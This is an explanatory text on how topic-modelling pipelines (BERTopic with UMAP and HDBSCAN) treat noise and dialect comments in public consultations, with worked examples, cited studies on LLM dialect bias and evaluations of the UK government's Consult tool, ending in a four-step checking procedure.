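
| Strategy | What BERTopic uses to choose a topic | What matters for a dialect comment |
|---|---|---|
| probabilities | HDBSCAN's estimate of how strongly the comment belongs to each cluster | Where UMAP placed it |
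| distributions (default) | Matches between short runs of words in the comment and each topic's typical words | Whether it shares words with the topic |
| c-tf-idf | Matches between the whole comment and each topic's typical words | Whether it shares words with the topic |
| embeddings | Similarity between the comment's embedding and each topic's average embedding | How far dialect moved the embedding |

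A threshold sets the lowest probability or similarity that BERTopic accepts. The default is 0, so under the two word-based strategies a comment can join a topic because of one shared word, even "the" if the analyst hasn't removed common words. In R, the function *bt_outliers_embeddings* applies the embeddings strategy with a default of 0.3, so two teams that keep the default threshold can get different noise shares. Neither value suits every embedding model. Unrelated texts had an average similarity of 0.41 in Yang's tests, so with that model a threshold of 0.3 would probably exclude very little.

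Matching on words works badly for dialect vocabulary. If "disnae" occurs only in comments labelled noise, it has no weight in any topic and can't help the comment find one. It also lowers the comment's similarity to every topic, because BERTopic gives rare words high weights. Take the Scots complaint about the number 14, and suppose that BERTopic ignores common words, here including "time" and "come". That leaves "14" and "late", which also occur in the transport topic, and "aye", "hauf", "disnae" and "ava", which occur in no topic. If topics average 2,000 words, a word that occurs 200 times overall has a weight of $\log(1 + 2000/200) \approx 2.40$, and one that occurs twice has a weight of 6.91. The comment's similarity to any topic then can't exceed

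$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2.40^2}{2 \times 2.40^2 + 4 \times 6.91^2}} \approx 0.24.$$

With the c-tf-idf strategy and a threshold of 0.3, the comment would stay in topic -1, although it is plainly about buses. With a threshold of 0, BERTopic would assign it to a topic based only on the words "14" and "late". It would probably choose transport, but a comment that shared only "late" with the topics might be grouped with complaints about bin collections.

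The embeddings strategy should suit dialect better, because dialect tends to move a comment away from every topic at once. Suppose a bus complaint in standard English is 0.60 from the average of the transport topic and 0.80 from the average of the roads topic. If dialect shifts the comment by 0.40 in a direction unrelated to its subject, the distances become 0.72 and 0.89, so transport is still the nearest topic.

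This can go wrong if Scots complaints about buses have already formed their own topic. With the same starting distances, a Scots comment about libraries would be 0.72 from the standard library topic and still 0.80 from the Scots bus topic, because the comment and the bus topic share the shift. If the shared shift were larger than about 0.53, the bus topic would be nearer, and the report would count the library comment as a complaint about buses.

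In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the embeddings strategy on data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. HDBSCAN had labelled 39.7% of 2.4 million English comments and 49.9% of about 290,000 posts as noise, and the strategy reassigned all of them to topics. Roughly 960,000 comments therefore have a topic only because it was the nearest one. Reviewers judged most labels adequate in samples of 200 posts and 200 comments, but the paper doesn't report separate results for the reassigned posts and comments.

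The figure of zero also covers only the texts that a language filter classified as English. The filter left 408,466 comments, or 14.4% of the total, without a topic. Many were in other languages, and others were very short or consisted of emojis. A similar filter in a council's software might mistake comments in Scots for another language and remove them before clustering, so the noise share wouldn't include them.

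Dube and colleagues then set aside a whole topic as low in substance if at least 79% of its comments were near-duplicates. Every comment in the topic received that label, whatever it said. Reassignment can therefore move an individually written comment from the noise into a group that the analyst later discards.

Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, relied less on reassigned texts. They studied accounts that posted mainly in Chinese but appeared in a stream that the social network X had classified as Japanese. HDBSCAN labelled 57.7% of a sample of 1.2 million texts as noise. The researchers then assigned all 14.5 million texts, including the noise, to the nearest cluster without a threshold. They warn that texts at a topic's edge are connected to it only by proximity, and that "its label describes only its core". They therefore used the topics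 only to draw up a list of categories, and based their reported figures on a language model's classification of individual texts.

A council could apply the same caution by reporting the two kinds of comment separately, for example as "212 comments on transport, and another 90 that were closest to this topic". But reassignment can't create a missing topic. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, 38 of the 50 comments about the closure of a day centre were noise. The embeddings strategy would assign those 38 to the nearest topics, perhaps health and libraries. The noise share would fall to zero, but the report would still have no topic for the closure.

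### Clustering without a noise label

K-means leaves no comment out, but its topics were much less coherent than HDBSCAN's in the course evaluations that de Groot and colleagues studied.

A few dialect comments would hardly blur a theme. If 15 Scots complaints with a shared shift of 0.40 join 212 standard ones, the cluster's average moves by $0.40 \times 15/227 \approx 0.03$. Vague and mixed comments cause most of the blurring because there are so many of them. If HDBSCAN would have labelled 40% of comments as noise, assigning them to clusters instead makes the average cluster two thirds larger.

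Small issues can also disappear. For a given number of clusters, k-means looks for the grouping with the lowest total squared distance between comments and their cluster averages. Merging two groups of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, whose averages are $D$ apart, raises this total by

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\,D^2.$$

Suppose the average of 50 comments about the day centre is 0.8 from the average of 400 comments about health. Merging the two groups raises the total squared distance, which k-means tries to minimize, by about 28. If there are also 200 comments about late buses and 200 about missing shelters, with averages 0.6 apart, merging those raises the total by 36. With only enough clusters to keep one of these pairs apart, k-means gets a lower total by separating the two bus subtopics and putting the day centre under health. Using more clusters would solve this, but the analyst may not know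 how many are enough.

Analysts who use k-means can keep some of the information that a noise label gives. They can record each comment's distance from its cluster average, then read the most distant comments in each cluster before naming it.

### Changing the text before embedding

Correcting typing errors is the mildest change. In the childcare survey by Jiang and colleagues, fewer comments were generally labelled as noise when the text was cleaner. Spelling checkers have more trouble with dialect. They may leave "disnae" alone but change "ava", Scots for "at all", to the name Ava. Before correcting spelling automatically, a team should run the checker on some dialect comments and read the results.

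Adding the survey question to each answer gives the embedding model context. The one-word answer "buses" means something different after "What works well in your area?" than after "What would you change?" But adding the same text to every answer makes all the embeddings more alike, which may bring dialect comments closer to standard ones but also bring different topics closer together. The question also doesn't explain dialect words such as "disnae", so I expect short answers to benefit more than longer ones in dialect.

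Rewriting a comment in the standard variety can remove most of the displacement, if the rewrite is accurate. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,495 tweets from African American English into standard American English, and only 16 attempts failed. A safety filter blocked ten of those, and it could also block angry comments in a consultation. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of the translations, and in 91.3% of cases they agreed on whether the meaning had survived. That figure isn't the share of translations that were accurate, although most verdicts were probably favourable.

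The study's main experiments show why a team shouldn't rely on a language model to preserve dialect unless asked to change it. The researchers gave six open-weight models the beginning of a tweet and compared the probabilities each assigned to two continuations, one in African American English and one in standard English. All six assigned a higher probability to the standard continuation, even when the beginning was in African American English. Results were more mixed when the models had to choose between the two, with one picking the matching dialect 63.4% of the time. The experiments didn't test the rewriting of consultation comments, but a model that extracts or summarises opinions might standardise the wording without anyone noticing.

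Grammar triggered the strongest preference for standard English, especially negative concord, in which two negatives express one negation, as in "ain't nobody". A careless rewrite could reverse the writer's opinion, for example by turning "I don't want no bus lane", which opposes the bus lane, into support for it.

Rewriting can also change how later software classifies a comment's tone. The researchers had the same models label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Among tweets whose label stayed the same after translation into standard English and back, 13% to 48%, depending on the model, had a different label in standard English than in dialect. This is a reason to be careful with rewriting, but also not to assume that a model classifies the original correctly. The models had 14 to 70 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may do better.

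The paper objects to translating people's words into standard English because doing so erases the dialect instead of reducing the bias against it. It also cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. A council can limit the harm by using the rewritten text only to calculate embeddings and keeping the original for quotations and for people reading the comments. The council would still need people who know the dialect to check a sample, starting with sentences that contain a negative.

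The researchers also tried a method that leaves the text unchanged. They averaged the differences between a model's internal states for dialect and standard versions of the same tweets, then used this average to adjust the model as it ran. In one model, this raised the share of tweet pairs with the same sentiment label from 74% to 86%. An analyst could similarly try subtracting the average dialect shift from the embeddings of dialect comments. This would remove the shift those comments share but not their scatter, and the analyst would have to know which comments were in dialect.

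### Clustering the noise again

Analysts can also set the clustered comments aside and run UMAP and HDBSCAN on the noise alone. UMAP then picks each comment's neighbours from the noise, so it is more likely to link dialect comments to one another. In the example with 1,000 comments, dialect writers wrote 10% of all comments but 19% of the noise (76 of 400 comments).

When Paz clustered the noise in data about students, at least two distinct groups appeared. With comments, a new group might consist of Scots comments on many subjects, because language is the most obvious thing they share. Someone could at least read them together and file them by subject. Because the noise is a smaller collection, UMAP is also more likely to produce groups that aren't real, so someone has to read the new clusters before they go into a report.

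Zve, Icard and colleagues (2025), in *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models*, tested whether outliers join topics as a collection grows. They used 102 French articles about TotalEnergies' plan for a research centre on an engineering school's campus, and 312 American articles about greenhouse gases. For each of 20 periods, they ran BERTopic with nine embedding models on all the articles published up to that point. On average, 80% of the French outliers and 81% of the English ones later joined a topic. The figure varied widely between models, from 41% to 100% for the English articles.

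These shares are less impressive than they sound because an outlier counted if it joined a topic in any later period. If an article had a 10% chance of being clustered by accident in each of 15 remaining runs, its chance of joining at least once would be $1 - 0.9^{15} \approx 79\%$. The real runs weren't independent, and Zve and colleagues found that different models often placed the same outliers in topics, so chance probably doesn't explain everything. But the percentages alone don't show how many outliers joined a lasting topic.

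Typical words in the French articles that did not join a topic included "greenpeace", "militant" and "recours" (a legal challenge), while the articles that did join one used more words linked to support for the project, such as "lobbying" and "cabinet". Words typical of the articles left out also tended to appear in more opinionated texts. This is weak evidence, from only 102 articles, but it suggests that waiting for more data in a consultation may help some viewpoints more than others.

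A consultation normally closes, so unusual comments can't gain neighbours from later responses, but a council that asks the same question every year could pool the answers. Five isolated dialect complaints a year would add up to 15 after three years, more than the 11 that BERTopic's defaults require for a cluster.

### Reading a sample of the noise

Reading a sample of the noise comments takes little time and can reveal a missing issue. Of the 400 noise comments in the example, 38 are about the day centre. A random sample of 50 would contain about five of these, and the chance of it containing none is less than 1%. The same sample has only a one in eight chance of including a point that only one person made. Reading all 400 comments would take less than seven hours at a minute each.

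A random sample can also correct the percentages without any change to the clustering. Let $q$ be the noise share, $p_c$ the proportion of clustered comments that raise an issue, and $p_s$ the proportion in the sample of noise. The estimate for all comments is

$$p = (1-q)\,p_c + q\,p_s.$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.4. The day centre appears in 2% of the clustered comments and about 9.5% of the noise. The corrected figure is therefore $0.6 \times 2\% + 0.4 \times 9.5\% = 5\%$, which is the true value. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about two percentage points. For buses, the correction from 21.6% to 24% is smaller than its margin of error of about three points, so the council would need to read more of the noise to be sure of the change.

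### Having a language model assign the themes

Consult, a tool built by the UK government's Incubator for AI, generates a list of themes from all available responses to a question. The policy team edits and approves the list, and a language model then assigns one or more of the themes to every response. Because the model assigns themes based on each response's text, a complaint written in Scots doesn't need close neighbours to receive one.

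In 2025, the team published evaluations of two live consultations and of a call for evidence by the Independent Water Commission. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) covered a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures, and *Consult Evaluation* (Incubator for AI, 2025) covered a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. Both scored the mapping by F1. For each response, F1 is twice the number of themes that Consult and the reviewer both chose, divided by the combined length of their two lists. If Consult chooses A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is $4/5 = 0.8$.

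| | Cosmetic procedures | Disability benefits |
|---|---|---|
| People who reviewed the mapping | 6 | 125 |
| Responses with no changes | 60% | 73% |
| Average F1 | 0.76 | 0.816 |
| Responses with a theme missing from the list, according to reviewers | 14% | 4.5% |
| Groups compared | None | By disability status |

In the benefits consultation, two reviewers also checked the same 17,000 responses independently. They chose identical themes 65% of the time, with an F1 of 0.710, so Consult agreed with a reviewer more often than the two reviewers agreed with each other. But reviewers saw Consult's themes before deciding, and accepting them took no effort. This probably raised all the scores, Consult's the most.

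The scores can be unstable. For responses from a campaign website, Consult's F1 was 0.46 and 0.42 when the Incubator for AI compared it with each of two reviewers, and about 0.86 in a later round with one reviewer per response. An increase this large is probably due more to how people reviewed the responses, or to changes in the theme list, than to better mapping.

A language model can also miss an opinion. In the Scottish consultation, Consult used the label "Other", for reasons missing from the list, 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given". Consult had apparently treated some responses as giving no reason when their reason wasn't on the list. Reviewers later felt that Consult's original, longer list had contained most of the missing themes, and that they should have changed it less. Reviewers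 sometimes used "Other" by mistake or for generally negative comments, so the 14% figure overstates how many responses raised something new.

Neither of the two consultation evaluations compared results by dialect, first language or spelling, but Incubator for AI checked for bias by disability status and found almost none. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.41% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 4.39% from those who reported none, and the F1 scores were 0.819 and 0.815 respectively. This is weak evidence about writing style, but the same check would work if readers first marked a sample of responses as standard or nonstandard. The check would be worth doing because the sentiment labels in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* often changed with dialect. Dialect may affect themes less, since themes depend more on subject than on tone.

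The same two evaluations also compared Consult's ranking of the themes by frequency with the reviewers' ranking, and the two were very similar. For the benefits consultation, this comparison left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question. The day centre, at exactly 5%, would only just have been included.

### A short procedure

A team that wants to keep using UMAP and HDBSCAN can find most of these problems with four checks:

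1. Publish the noise share for each question, and state whether the percentages refer to all comments or only to clustered ones. Include comments that a language or length filter removed before clustering.
2. Compare the noise share across groups. If participants weren't asked about their first language or dialect, have readers mark a random sample of comments by writing style. A group of 100 comments gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a small gap may be chance. Check as well whether one style fills the smallest clusters.
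3. Run the analysis again with several values of n_neighbors, min_cluster_size and min_samples, and with about twenty seeds for the settings you choose. Note which themes appear only in some runs, and which comments are noise in nearly all of them.
4. Read the comments that are left, or a random sample if there are too many. Add any missing themes and correct the percentages with the formula above. Then read the comments that were noise in nearly every run, but keep them out of the random sample unless they were drawn for it, because they would distort the estimate.
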